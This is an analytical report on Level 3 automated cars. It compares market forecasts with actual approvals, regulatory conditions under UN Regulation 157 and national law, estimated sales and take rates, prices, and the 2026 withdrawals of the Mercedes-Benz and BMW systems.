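| McKinsey | Pandemic period | New premium cars with a Level 3 or higher traffic-jam system | 20–30% of sales in 2025 |
| McKinsey | January 2023 | New cars with Level 3 or higher, base scenario | 12% of sales in 2030 |

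All of these forecasts concern cars on sale or cars sold. None of them concerns how often owners would switch the system on.

### From a launch date to a market share

Consultancies usually start a market model by estimating when a system will become available and how it will spread from expensive cars to cheaper ones. They then estimate how many buyers will pay for it at the expected price, and multiply the resulting share of cars by a forecast of total car sales. In its pandemic-era model, McKinsey treated availability and customer adoption as the two main factors, with regulation affecting both, and ran nine scenarios.

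Small errors multiply in a model like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that Level 3 launches at the end of 2020 and that the share of new cars offering it rises by 6 percentage points a year, to 30 per cent in 2025. If half of the buyers who are offered it choose it, 15 per cent of new cars will have it. If the launch slips by two years and only a quarter of those buyers choose it, 18 per cent of new cars will offer it in 2025 and 4.5 per cent will have it. Neither change is extreme, but together they reduce forecast sales by 70 per cent.

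Forecasts can most easily become too optimistic in their assumed launch dates. McKinsey warned in its pandemic article that many of the carmakers' target dates would probably slip, yet its base scenario assumed that further delays would not keep the technology off the market. The 2023 base scenario assumed that carmakers would meet their announced timelines. Carmakers had met none of the seven first promises in the preceding section, so a scenario with on-time launches looks more like a best case than a central one.

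Estimates of willingness to pay can also be too high. In McKinsey's 2021 survey of more than 25,000 consumers, about a quarter were very likely to choose an advanced automated feature in their next car. Two-thirds of that group, or about one in six respondents, would pay $10,000 for a Level 4 highway system. A chart in McKinsey's *Paying up for autonomous driving* shows half of consumers willing to pay about that much, but it covers only people who said they were likely to buy. Both results are for Level 4, which is worth more to a driver than Level 3 because it never needs the driver as a backup.

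Survey respondents may not understand the systems they are asked to price. According to BCG's *Autonomous Vehicles*, fewer than 5 per cent of consumers accurately understand the capabilities and risks of Level 2+ and Level 3 systems. The same doubt seems to apply to BCG's September 2014 survey of more than 1,500 American drivers, in which 55 per cent said they would probably buy a partially self-driving car within about five years.

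Modellers also have to choose an older technology to estimate how fast a new one will spread. BCG used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, to judge which regions would adopt automated driving fastest. The driver remains responsible throughout when using adaptive cruise control, so it is a doubtful guide to a feature that shifts responsibility towards the manufacturer.

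Many headline figures are also conditional, so a newspaper that repeats only the number presents a scenario as a prediction. McKinsey's 15 per cent for fully autonomous cars in 2030 applied "once technological and regulatory issues have been resolved", and BCG said mass adoption would have to wait for answers on liability, cyberattacks, mapping and social resistance. These conditions are reasonable, but the firms did not estimate how likely they were to be met by the stated year.

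The consultancies also had a commercial interest, because they sell advice to carmakers and a forecast of slow change would have given clients less reason to buy it. BCG told carmakers in its January 2015 release that they needed to act now. This doesn't show that anyone inflated a figure.

### Forecasters who had doubts

Some people in the industry were more cautious, although much of their caution concerned other levels of automation. In a TU-Automotive survey of 300 industry executives, reported in MediaPost's *76% See Full Self-Driving Cars At Least 10 Years Away*, three-quarters expected Level 5 cars to take at least ten years to be ready for the market. An executive could hold that view and still expect Level 3 within two years, so the result is not evidence of scepticism about Level 3.

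Early in Underwood's study, 13 of 23 panelists (57 per cent) said that nobody would ever sell kits to convert ordinary cars into fully self-driving ones. That scepticism makes the panel's confidence about freeways harder to dismiss as general enthusiasm.

McKinsey's conservative scenario from the pandemic period came closest to a doubtful forecast about Level 3 itself. In that scenario, low customer interest, late technology and reluctant regulators left very few new cars in 2030 with Level 3 or higher. McKinsey also observed that carmakers at the 2020 Consumer Electronics Show had shifted, at least temporarily, from Levels 3 and 4 to more advanced versions of Level 2. But it did not attach a probability to any of its scenarios, so readers could not tell how seriously to take the conservative one.

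Public forecasting platforms and prediction markets deal with this by asking for a probability on a question with a written rule for deciding the outcome. Neither Underwood nor the consultancies did that, so nobody can check the calibration of their forecasts in the strict sense. One can only measure how far the dates and shares were from the outcome.

### How the forecasts had moved by 2026

McKinsey has surveyed industry leaders every two years on when they expect adoption. In 2023, respondents expected it two or three years later than before. In 2025, McKinsey's *Where to next?* reported that the expected dates had slipped by another one to two years for most uses.

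According to the news site Movemnt, McKinsey surveyed 91 decision-makers in January 2025, with 43 from the European Union, 35 from North America and only 13 from Asia. They expected automated private cars, apparently at Level 4, to become viable in 2032, whereas the 2023 respondents had expected 2030. Both groups therefore thought viability was seven years away. In the 2025 survey, 49 per cent of respondents thought that private cars would centre on Level 2+ functions instead of Level 3, and they largely expected Level 3 to be a luxury or niche product.

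BCG changed its view even more. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), on which BCG collaborated, forecast that Level 3 would make up "only a small fraction of sales" by 2035 and possibly beyond, and that Level 4 would reach about 4 per cent of new private cars. Ten years earlier, BCG had thought that 25 per cent was achievable by 2035, including 10 per cent for fully autonomous cars.

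The 2025 forecast used five inputs: consumer trust, prices and willingness to pay, technical obstacles, regulation, and the network of companies and services that automated cars need. The forecasters varied each input to see how much Level 4 sales would change. They estimated that a technological breakthrough would raise Level 4's share of sales in 2035 from 4 to 7.5 per cent, while hostile regulation, perhaps after serious accidents, would lower it to about 0.5 per cent. They did not expect rapid adoption even with the most favourable change.

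The forecasters also described specific weaknesses of Level 3. Drivers have to take over within about ten seconds and can never fully disengage, and manufacturers become liable. The system costs $7,000 to $10,000, almost as much as Level 4, while Level 2+ costs up to $3,000. In effect, the forecasters now considered Level 3 poor value, which is a stronger criticism than saying it was late.

By April 2026 S&P Global had reached a similar position. It expected Level 2+ to become the mainstream form of automation between 2026 and 2030 and Level 3 to remain a smaller, slower-growing niche. But it thought the long-term outlook for Level 3 was improving, because cheaper sensors, faster computers and better AI development tools should make later programmes more viable than the first.

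Some forecasters had become cautious, but in June 2025 the analyst firm Berg Insight (2025) expected Level 3 to spread quickly over the following years and reach 8.6 per cent of new cars, or 7.7 million vehicles.

### The 291,000 Level 3 cars of 2025

In the same month, the research firm MarketsandMarkets estimated in *Level 3 Autonomous Vehicles Market* (2025) that sales of Level 3 cars were 291,000 in 2025, many more than the launches would suggest. It forecast 8.7 million in 2035, a growth rate of 40.5 per cent a year. A companion article, *Level 3 Autonomous Vehicle Market Set to Hit 8.7 Million Units*, describes the category as hands-off, eyes-off driving under defined conditions, which sounds like Level 3 as SAE defines it.

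The figure of 291,000 cars in MarketsandMarkets' *Level 3 Autonomous Cars Market* (2025) doesn't fit the report's description of the market. An abstract of the report names California, Nevada and Germany as the leaders in approval and deployment, and says use in Japan is limited because Honda made only 100 cars. Nearly all of the 291,000 cars would therefore have to be Mercedes-Benz and BMW models sold with an expensive option in Germany, California and Nevada.

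The regional forecast has the same problem. MarketsandMarkets expected 2.6 million Level 3 cars in Asia Pacific in 2035, after ten years of growth at 50.4 per cent a year. That implies about 44,000 cars in 2025 (2.6 million divided by 1.504 to the power of ten), but the firm itself could identify only 100 in the region, all Hondas.

Most likely, the firm counted cars with hardware that could support Level 3. It mentions a Zeekr model, unveiled in March 2025, that was "level 3-ready" and would receive the full function through a software update once regulators approved it. The firm may instead have counted every car in a model line that offered the option, whether or not the buyer chose it. Either method counts potential Level 3 cars, so the installed fleet, meaning cars on the road with a working and enabled system, would be much smaller.

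The forecast for 2035 also depends on the starting figure. If the true number in 2025 were a tenth as large, the same growth of 40.5 per cent a year would lead to about 870,000 cars in 2035 instead of 8.7 million.

MarketsandMarkets' wider forecasts show how much these totals can depend on the definition. *Self-driving Cars Market worth 76,217 thousand units in 2035* (2025) forecast 76.2 million "self-driving cars" for 2035. The 2026 edition, *Self-Driving Cars Market*, forecasts 51.2 million, about a third fewer, and includes cars from Level 1, where the driver still does most of the driving, upwards. The newer edition starts from 31.5 million cars in 2026, while the older one counted 37.1 million in 2024, so the firm had probably changed what it was counting as well as how fast it expected the market to grow.

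## Approvals and the conditions attached to them

A car can have every sensor that Level 3 needs and still be a Level 2 car, because a public authority has to approve the system before drivers may use it. Drivers could not use Level 3 until traffic law let them look away from the road and vehicle law included a technical standard that an authority could test the system against. Germany changed its traffic law in 2017, but no such standard applied there until January 2021, and Audi had promised to launch its system between those dates.

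### Permission without a route to approval

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in June 2017. One new section permits highly or fully automated driving functions if they can steer and brake the car, obey the traffic rules, let the driver override them at any moment, and warn the driver in good time to take over. Another gives the driver the right to look away.

The law also required the function either to match a description in international technical rules that applied in Germany or to have an exemption under the EU's type-approval law. In 2017 no international rules described a Level 3 function, and the UN rule on steering, Regulation 79, banned continuous automatic steering above 10 km/h. Germany could not set its own standard, because EU law governs the technical requirements for cars and does not let member states add their own.

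Germany's 2017 law on automated driving functions ordered an evaluation of how the new rules worked in practice. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (April 2021) reported that nobody had registered a car with such a function in Germany and that the government knew of no application for type approval. With no approved cars to evaluate, the report covered rule-making and research instead.

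Its explanation was that the UN had finished the first suitable technical rule only in mid-2020. It also thought carmakers needed a lot of time to make their systems mature enough and to keep up with the continuing debate about requirements.

The same report complicates Audi's explanation that it had no way to get the A8's system approved, because according to the Bundesregierung an exemption had been possible all along. A carmaker would have needed a member state to defend its application before a committee of EU governments, and from November 2018 the European Commission had guidelines for such cases. No carmaker tried this in Germany. An exemption could be limited in time or in the number of cars, which probably made it unattractive to a company that had to recover its development costs across Europe.

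Japan avoided the gap because its amended traffic and vehicle laws took effect together in April 2020. Its technical specifications for Level 3 largely matched the criteria that the UN adopted two months later, because Japan and Germany had led the UN drafting. Honda received approval seven months after the Japanese rules took effect.

Germany's first approval came about 54 months after its traffic law changed, but only 11 months after the technical standard took effect. A forecaster who counted from the 2017 law change would have expected cars far too early. The date of the technical standard was a much better starting point in both countries, although two cases can't establish a typical delay.

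### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The UN working group on steering wrote requirements for one function at a time, because lifting the 10 km/h ban outright would have allowed many kinds of automatic steering for which no safety requirements existed. It began with steering aids that the driver supervises, then moved on to a Level 3 system for motorway jams.

The group put its draft to a vote in March 2020. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2020, and it took effect as Regulation 157 on 22 January 2021, after a six-month notice period. This first version covered only passenger cars travelling in a single lane at up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rule-making, the drafters left out other vehicles to finish on schedule.

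To get an approval, a carmaker applies to one country's approval authority and gives a testing organisation a sample car and its technical documents. The testers audit how the maker designed the system for safety, then test the car on a track and on public roads. If the car passes, the authority issues an approval number.

The requirements are quite specific. One of the hardest situations for a Level 3 car is another driver cutting in close ahead at a lower speed. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) states when the car must avoid a collision. The other car has to have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time left before impact has to be longer than

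v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. The 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before full braking. The rest is the time margin needed to shed the speed difference at 6 m/s², which is hard braking. If the other car is 20 km/h slower (5.6 m/s), the limit is about 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. At 40 km/h slower it is about 1.28 seconds, or 14 metres. Below these limits the system still has to do what it can, but the regulation accepts that it may not avoid the crash.

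The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver. The car has to issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is awake and able to respond, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it can't confirm at least two such signs within 30 seconds, it has to warn the driver, then issue a takeover request no more than 15 seconds later. When a takeover request starts, any film on the car's own screen has to stop.

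In September 2020, before the rule took effect, Germany proposed raising the rule's speed limit to 130 km/h and allowing automatic lane changes. Together these changes would turn a traffic-jam system into one for ordinary motorway driving. The transport ministry wanted drivers to be able to use the system for more of their time on the motorway. A study for the government suggested that traffic-jam systems could prevent about 8 per cent of Autobahn crashes if every car had one, while systems with a wider operating domain could prevent up to half of all crashes outside towns.

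The UN forum adopted the extension in June 2022, and it took effect in January 2023. FEMA, the federation of European motorcyclists' associations, responded in *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022) that motorcycle safety had to come first when automated cars change lanes at high speed. A system may run above 60 km/h, up to the 130 km/h limit, only if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place when the driver doesn't respond.

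No company has yet sold a system that uses the whole speed range. Under the regulation, the carmaker must declare a top speed based on how far ahead the system's sensors can see, because the system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. At 5 m/s², the hardest braking the regulation treats as routine, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h, 70 metres from 95 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h, not counting the distance it travels while the system reacts. Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, a car travelling at 130 km/h must recognise a stopped vehicle or a lost load from nearly five times as far away as one travelling at 60 km/h.

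### Why each country still has to act

Regulation 157 is part of a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A new regulation binds every member country that doesn't object in time. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply Regulation 157, including the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

An approval in one of those 57 countries therefore carries over to the others, but only for the car as a piece of equipment. The regulation expressly leaves the rules for drivers to each country, so a driver who watches a film in an approved car can still be breaking the law. Each country has to decide in its own traffic law whether a driver may look away from the road, what the driver must still do, and who is liable.

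The car also has to obey traffic rules that differ between countries. In a German motorway jam, drivers must form a corridor between lanes for emergency vehicles. Under Regulation 157, an automated car should leave its lane to do this only where national rules or local habits call for it. Carmakers have to build in and test such differences, so *ALKS*, from the Dutch approval authority RDW, requires the manufacturer to name the countries for which it wants approval.

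Britain does its own review of cars that already have a UN approval. A 2018 law requires the government to keep a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves, and the country's insurance rules for automated vehicles depend on that list. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that a car with a Regulation 157 approval should qualify, but the agency still checks that the approval covers the United Kingdom, and that the maker has shown that the car can follow British traffic rules and has tested it sufficiently in Britain. The agency also asks how investigators can download data from the car's recorder. A maker that wants to add the feature to cars already on the road through a software update must explain how owners will consent and learn that they have to tell their insurer.

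In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, but the states decide whether an automated system may operate, so a company has to get permission state by state. Every extra country or state adds some work, even where approval is certain. A forecast of "Level 3 in Europe" based on one approval would have left out this work.

### The approvals

Public authorities have made six main decisions on Level 3 cars for ordinary customers in Japan, Germany and the United States:

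- Japan, 11 November 2020: the transport ministry approved Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot.
- Germany, December 2021: the Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot at up to 60 km/h. It was the first system approved under Regulation 157.
- Nevada, January 2023: the state cleared Drive Pilot, its first permission in the United States.
- California, 8 June 2023: the state's motor vehicle department gave Mercedes-Benz a deployment permit for Drive Pilot.
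- Germany, in time for the first deliveries in March 2024: the federal authority approved BMW's Personal Pilot L3 at up to 60 km/h.
- Germany, December 2024: the federal authority approved Drive Pilot at up to 95 km/h.

Mercedes-Benz accounts for four of the six approvals, so they represent the experience of only three companies. The total also depends on how approvals are counted. The Deutscher Bundestag paper reports that the federal authority had granted two Level 3 approvals by April 2026, one for each manufacturer's system. The 95 km/h version was presumably counted as an update to Mercedes-Benz's existing approval. A forecasting question about the number of approvals in Germany would need to specify whether such updates count.

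To get its California deployment permit, Mercedes-Benz had to describe the operating domain, certify that it had tested the system and considered it safe, and provide insurance or a bond of 5 million dollars. It also had to write a plan telling police and rescue crews how to deal with the cars. Three companies already held deployment permits, but according to the California DMV, Mercedes-Benz was the first that could sell or lease automated cars to the public. The permit listed highways in five regions and Interstate 15 towards Nevada.

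The 95 km/h approval came 23 months after the UN extension took effect, compared with 11 months for the original 60 km/h version. Mercedes-Benz offered the faster version to existing owners as a free software update that required no new parts. The sensors and brakes sold since 2022 were therefore good enough for 95 km/h, but Mercedes-Benz still had to improve the software and satisfy the authority that it was safe. The approved speed was 35 km/h below the legal maximum.

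### What the conditions are for

The table compares what the regulation allows with what customers could use. A dash means the approval notice or the maker's announcement gives no limit of that kind, though the system may still not switch on.

| | UN Regulation 157, since 2023 | Honda, Japan | Drive Pilot, California | Drive Pilot, Germany, 95 km/h version | BMW, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
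| Top speed | 130 km/h; 60 km/h if the car can't change lanes to stop safely | About 50 km/h, after starting below about 30 km/h | 40 mph (64 km/h) | 95 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Roads | No pedestrians or cyclists; barrier between directions | Motorways, except sharp curves and toll plazas | Named highways; no construction zones | Whole Autobahn network, right-hand lane | Motorways with separated carriageways |
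| Daylight | — | No blinding low sun | Daylight only | — | Works in the dark |
| Weather | Speed must suit the weather; bad weather can end the session | No heavy rain, snow or dense fog | No heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads or other weather that impairs the system | — | — |
| Vehicle ahead | — | Required, and one behind | — | Required | — |
| Temperature | — | — | Only as part of the weather rule | — | — |

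The Honda limits come from the Japanese transport ministry's approval and are the narrowest in the table.

Speed limits follow from sensor range and stopping distance, as the arithmetic above shows. They also reduce the harm if the system makes a mistake, since crash energy, like braking distance, rises with the square of speed.

Because the car is restricted to motorways, it doesn't have to predict events such as a child stepping off a kerb or an oncoming driver turning across its path. Regulation 157 still requires the car, at speeds up to 60 km/h, to avoid a pedestrian who walks into an unobstructed lane, because people sometimes get out of broken-down cars.

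The daylight condition reflects the car's dependence on cameras, which capture less detail in the dark and can lose lane markings. BMW Group said its system could work at night because of a highly sensitive lidar sensor, which measures distance with laser light, alongside radar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras. BMW was the first to offer this night-time ability, so Drive Pilot presumably worked only in daylight at that time.

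Spray and fog shorten the distance at which sensors can recognise an obstacle, and a wet road lengthens the car's stopping distance. The UN regulation lists bad weather among the events that should lead to a takeover request, along with roadworks, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The system is therefore most likely to hand control back to the driver just as driving becomes harder.

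A vehicle ahead makes the system's task easier. The lane it has just driven through is probably clear, it sets a reasonable speed, and the car can follow its path where lane markings are faint. The German rule that keeps Drive Pilot in the right-hand lane presumably serves a similar purpose. Traffic there is slower, and a car that has to stop without its driver's help needs to cross at most one lane marking to reach the hard shoulder.

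Temperature is the condition with the least official documentation. Journalists who tried the first German version of Drive Pilot reported that it would not switch on near freezing, which could rule out many winter mornings for a commuter in Bavaria. At those temperatures, a road that looks damp may be icy, and the car can't easily measure grip before it brakes. Ice or slush can also cover a sensor.

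### How much of a commute qualifies

The conditions multiply, so several mild-looking restrictions can leave very little. Consider a 40 km commute with a system like the first German version of Drive Pilot. The shares below are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that they are independent of one another:

- motorway with the right layout: 0.6 of the distance
- dense traffic slow enough for the system: 0.25
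- daylight: 0.7
- dry road: 0.75
- a suitable car ahead: 0.95

Multiplying them gives 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.075. About 7.5 per cent of the commute qualifies, or 3 km out of 40.

A higher speed limit mainly changes the traffic factor. If the system could handle twice as much of the traffic, this factor would rise to 0.5 and the result would double to about 15 per cent, or 6 km. Removing the daylight condition instead, as BMW did, would raise the result from 7.5 to 10.7 per cent, or 4.3 km. With these numbers, the driver gains more from the faster system than from the one that works at night, although someone who commutes before dawn in winter would prefer the night system.

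The estimate that 52.5 per cent of driving is both light and dry assumes that darkness and rain are independent, which is probably wrong. They tend to coincide in winter, which leaves slightly more days with neither. Depending on how they overlap, the share could be from 45 to 70 per cent, and the qualifying distance from 2.6 to 4 km.

Rain also causes jams, so a smaller share of dry driving is in dense traffic. If dense traffic is twice as common on wet roads as on dry ones, that share is only 20 per cent, and the qualifying distance falls to 2.4 km. None of these corrections changes the distance much, and the limit on traffic speed reduces it far more than any of them.

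Measuring by distance understates the benefit in one respect, because cars move slowly in jams. If the driver covers the 3 km at 40 km/h and the rest at 80 km/h, the qualifying part takes four and a half minutes of a 32-minute trip, or 14 per cent of the time. But if a construction zone and a gap in the traffic divide that part into three equal stretches, each lasts 90 seconds, which is too short for most people to answer an email, and each may end with a takeover request.

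An approval is a weak guide to how much a system is used. The 95 km/h approval covered the whole Autobahn network, but drivers can use the system only when the conditions on traffic, lane and vehicle ahead are all met at once, and the length of the network doesn't show how often that happens.

### China's permits

China doesn't apply Regulation 157 and has its own sequence of permits. A company first needs permission to test on public roads. To market a model, it then needs a product permit, China's closest equivalent to type approval, which may still limit who can drive the car and where.

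According to press reports, the industry ministry issued the first two product permits for Level 3 cars in December 2025. One covered a Changan model at up to 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing, and the other covered an Arcfox, a BAIC brand, at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Both allowed use only on designated roads, and companies linked to the makers were to operate the cars in a pilot scheme. The permits went beyond testing, but a private buyer still couldn't order a Level 3 car and use it freely. On the milestones used earlier, the permits count as "approved" but not "on sale".

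Volkswagen's permission to run trials in Hefei from October 2026 is only a test permit, as is the one BYD obtained at about the same time. California's record suggests that a test permit is little help in predicting when deployment will be approved. Mercedes-Benz had permission to test automated cars there from September 2014 and received its deployment permit almost nine years later. It was presumably not waiting on the state for all of that time, since a company can get a test permit long before it has anything to sell, and Mercedes-Benz had no finished Level 3 product for most of the period.

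China's mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, which was public by September 2026, matters more for a forecast than another test permit. Under a pilot scheme, officials judge each model separately and a company can't know in advance exactly what will satisfy them, whereas a mandatory standard sets out what every manufacturer's system has to do. In Japan and Germany, the first approvals came within a year of such a standard taking effect. China may move faster because it already has approved models, although officials can still restrict where the cars may run.

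### The global regulation of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems. The earlier Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways and, since 2023, lane changes there. The new rules cover automated driving in general, including cars that need no driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reported that the forum also amended about ninety existing vehicle regulations to accommodate cars with automated systems and future designs without ordinary driver controls.

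The new framework also takes a broader approach to safety than Regulation 157, which includes precise tests such as the cut-in formula. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026), it adds common criteria for validating a system, a safety management system that the manufacturer must run over the product's life, and monitoring after the cars are on the road. This suits systems that will face situations nobody can list in advance, but it gives the authority more to judge and may make it harder to predict how long an approval will take.

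In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation (FIA) welcomed the user guidance that the rules require, but warned that a car's technical ability to drive doesn't ensure that an ordinary owner will know how to operate it safely. That concern applies especially to Level 3, where the owner is part of the safety system.

The United States and China, neither of which is a party to Regulation 157, both supported the new rules. Their support does not make the rules binding at home. Under the separate 1998 agreement on global technical regulations, a country that votes for a regulation agrees to start its own process for adopting it, but it decides the outcome. Countries will still need traffic laws on what a person in the driver's seat may do.

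Connected Automated Driving reported that the new regulation was expected to take effect about a month after its adoption. Regulation 157 took effect seven months after its adoption, and the first approval under it came 11 months later. If the first approvals under the new regulation also come 11 months after it takes effect, they would come around the middle of 2027. If the seven-month wait is repeated too, they would come at the end of 2027. Both estimates are based on a single precedent and depend on a carmaker having a system ready to submit.

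## Sales, prices and withdrawals, measured against the forecasts

No carmaker or public authority has published how many Level 3 cars are on the road. The available counts come from a press release, a public-records request and two notices to car dealers, and each measures something slightly different. None exceeds 114 cars, whereas forecasts for 2025 were in the millions.

### Counting the cars

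Honda (2021) planned a limited run of 100 Legend saloons with Traffic Jam Pilot, for lease only, starting on 5 March 2021. This production plan capped the number of cars that could reach drivers. Honda had reportedly placed about 80 of them by early 2022. If so, it had not leased the full run after about a year, and weak demand may have mattered as much as the cap. Honda stopped building the Legend for Japan at the end of 2021 because it was closing the factory, according to Carscoops. It had announced the closure in 2017, so the end of production is weak evidence about Level 3.

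Germany should have the most Level 3 cars, because two carmakers sold the option there, but the Deutscher Bundestag paper of May 2026 found that the number of systems fitted and sold is not public. The Federal Statistical Office had no data either, and the registration authority counts cars by model, so its figures don't show which cars have the option. The paper mentions "hundreds" of newly registered S-Class and 7 Series cars since the approvals, which seems low for several years of sales and may refer to a shorter period. The registration authority has approved about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 and Level 4 trials, which it can count because carmakers need a special permit for them.

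Fortune's *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S* gives figures for California, obtained through a public-records request to the state's motor vehicle department. On 11 April 2024, about four months after sales began, California dealers had 65 Mercedes cars with Drive Pilot available. By 19 April they had sold one of them. Fortune first reported all 65 as sold and then corrected the article, so any source that repeats the original figure overstates California's sales by a factor of 65. Dealers in Nevada also offered the cars, but Fortune had no figure for them, and Mercedes-Benz would not confirm any sales numbers.

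The other American figures come from service campaigns, which are voluntary repairs or updates, not safety recalls. In September 2024, Mercedes-Benz USA's *Replace DRIVE PILOT Supplemental Booklet* (2024) called for dealers to replace a printed booklet in 33 cars of model year 2024. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025) covered 114 cars of model years 2024 and 2025. The new software let the system work in more situations, including some construction zones.

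The number of cars in a campaign is only a rough guide to the number equipped, because a campaign covers only the cars that need a particular fix. The 33 cars with the wrong booklet were about half the number that dealers in California alone had in stock five months earlier, so that campaign must have left out many equipped cars. The software campaign probably came closer to the full total, because Mercedes-Benz described the update as one for equipped vehicles generally, but it would have missed any car that left the factory with the new software.

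The counts from both campaigns could also overstate the fleet in use, because dealers have to update unsold cars too, and some sold cars may belong to people who never paid for the subscription or let it lapse. The 114 probably approximates the number of Level 3 cars Mercedes-Benz had supplied to the American market by mid-2025. Fewer people would have been using the system.

### A rough take rate

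The take rate is 114 cars divided by the number of buyers who could have chosen Drive Pilot. Consumer Reports' *Preview* of the 2027 S-Class puts the model's sales at about 6,500 in the previous year. At that rate, Mercedes would have sold 9,750 in the 18 months between the start of American Drive Pilot sales and the software campaign. Drive Pilot was also available on the electric EQS saloon, for which the table uses a guess of 3,000 sales a year.

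The national figure is misleading because Mercedes-Benz could legally sell the feature only in California and Nevada, so buyers in other states could not choose it. The right-hand column assumes that those two states account for a quarter of American sales of these models, which is also a guess.

| Models counted | Take rate, whole United States | Take rate, California and Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| S-Class only | 1.2% (114 of 9,750) | 4.7% (114 of about 2,440) |
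| S-Class and EQS | 0.8% (114 of 14,250) | 3.2% (114 of about 3,560) |

A take rate of 3 to 5 per cent among buyers who could use the system is low for an option that carmakers expected to define their flagships. The true rate is probably even lower, since some of the 114 cars may have been unsold. But buyers can only choose from what dealers have ordered, and with only a few dozen cars per state, many customers never saw one.

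Applying the American take rate of 5 per cent to Germany gives a rough idea of the missing number. Suppose German buyers took 15,000 S-Class, EQS and 7 Series cars in 2025, a deliberately generous figure. At the American rate, 750 of them would have had Level 3. The German option worked on the whole Autobahn network, so demand may have been higher, and a rate of 20 per cent would give 3,000. The United States would add about 75 cars a year, and Japan none. A reasonable guess for worldwide sales of Level 3 cars in 2025 is therefore around 1,000, and probably no more than about 3,000.

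### What buyers paid

Reports of the German price vary, mostly because of tax and contract length. Auto-Medienportal's *Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot* (2022) reported that customers could order the system from May 2022 for 5,000 euros in the S-Class, or for 7,430 euros in the EQS as part of a larger assistance package, both before value-added tax. Germany's 19 per cent tax brings the S-Class price to 5,950 euros, the price in Mercedes-Benz's announcement of the 95 km/h version. The Automag reported that the price had not changed. Fortune described the European payment as a three-year membership, so the S-Class option cost almost 2,000 euros a year.

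American customers paid 2,500 dollars a year and had to order a car with the right hardware. BMW charged 6,000 euros for its system at launch. BMWBlog later found it listed at 5,110 euros, perhaps without tax or after a price change.

| System | Price | Top speed | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, Germany | From €5,950 for three years | 60 km/h, then 95 km/h | The system |
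| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, US | $2,500 a year, plus hardware | 40 mph (64 km/h) | The system |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3, Germany | €6,000 | 60 km/h | The system |
| BMW Motorway and City Assistant (Level 2+), iX3 | €1,450 | 130 km/h | The driver |

BMW's Level 2+ system costs about a quarter as much as its Level 3 option did, yet it steers at more than twice the speed, changes lanes when the driver glances at a mirror, and stops at red lights in town. The system's approval under the UN rules for driver assistance allows BMW to offer it in 60 countries, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*. The Level 3 option was available only in Germany. For the extra 4,550 euros, buyers got only the right to look away in slow motorway traffic.

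How much that right is worth depends on how often a driver can use it. The commuter in the earlier example could use the first German version of Drive Pilot for about four and a half minutes each way, or 33 hours over a year of 220 working days. At about 1,980 euros a year, that is 60 euros an hour. If the faster version doubled the qualifying time, the cost would fall to 30 euros an hour. Auto-Medienportal's headline described the system as cheaper than having one's own chauffeur. That is true of the total cost, but a chauffeur also drives at night, in the rain and all the way to the destination.

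A low average value makes a take rate of a few per cent unsurprising, but it doesn't rule out a niche market, because a buyer who sits in traffic jams for two hours a day would get a much better deal.

### The withdrawals of 2026

Mercedes-Benz withdrew first. In January 2026 the business newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the updated S-Class, due at the end of that month, would not have Drive Pilot. In Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, company spokesman Tobias Mueller said Mercedes-Benz did not want to offer a system without much benefit for customers, and expected to offer another with "much more customer benefit" within two or three years. Mercedes-Benz also told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the American rules, which require it to certify a Level 3 system state by state.

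High costs also influenced the decision to withdraw the system, according to a Handelsblatt report cited by EVMagz. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* partly attributed the withdrawal to how few customers, even in this class, would pay several thousand euros for a system with many restrictions. Mercedes-Benz calls the withdrawal a pause. It offers MB.Drive Assist Pro in the system's place, a Level 2++ system that can follow a navigation route through city streets while the driver supervises.

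In February the trade weekly Automobilwoche reported that BMW would drop Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series, due in late April. A company spokesperson cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW confirmed the decision in March, in a question-and-answer session after its annual conference, saying that "demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable", BMWBlog reported. BMW left open a return to higher levels of automation once it had a viable business model. The 7 Series was due to get the iX3's Level 2 system instead.

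The two companies gave similar reasons, both about what customers got for their money. Neither said that the system was unsafe or that a regulator had forced it to stop. That isn't strong evidence that safety played no part, because companies have a reason to prefer a commercial explanation to a technical one. But the take rate and prices fit the explanation they gave. A low take rate would also hurt profits more than usual, because developing expensive sensors and going through a long approval process costs about the same for 1,000 cars as for 100,000.

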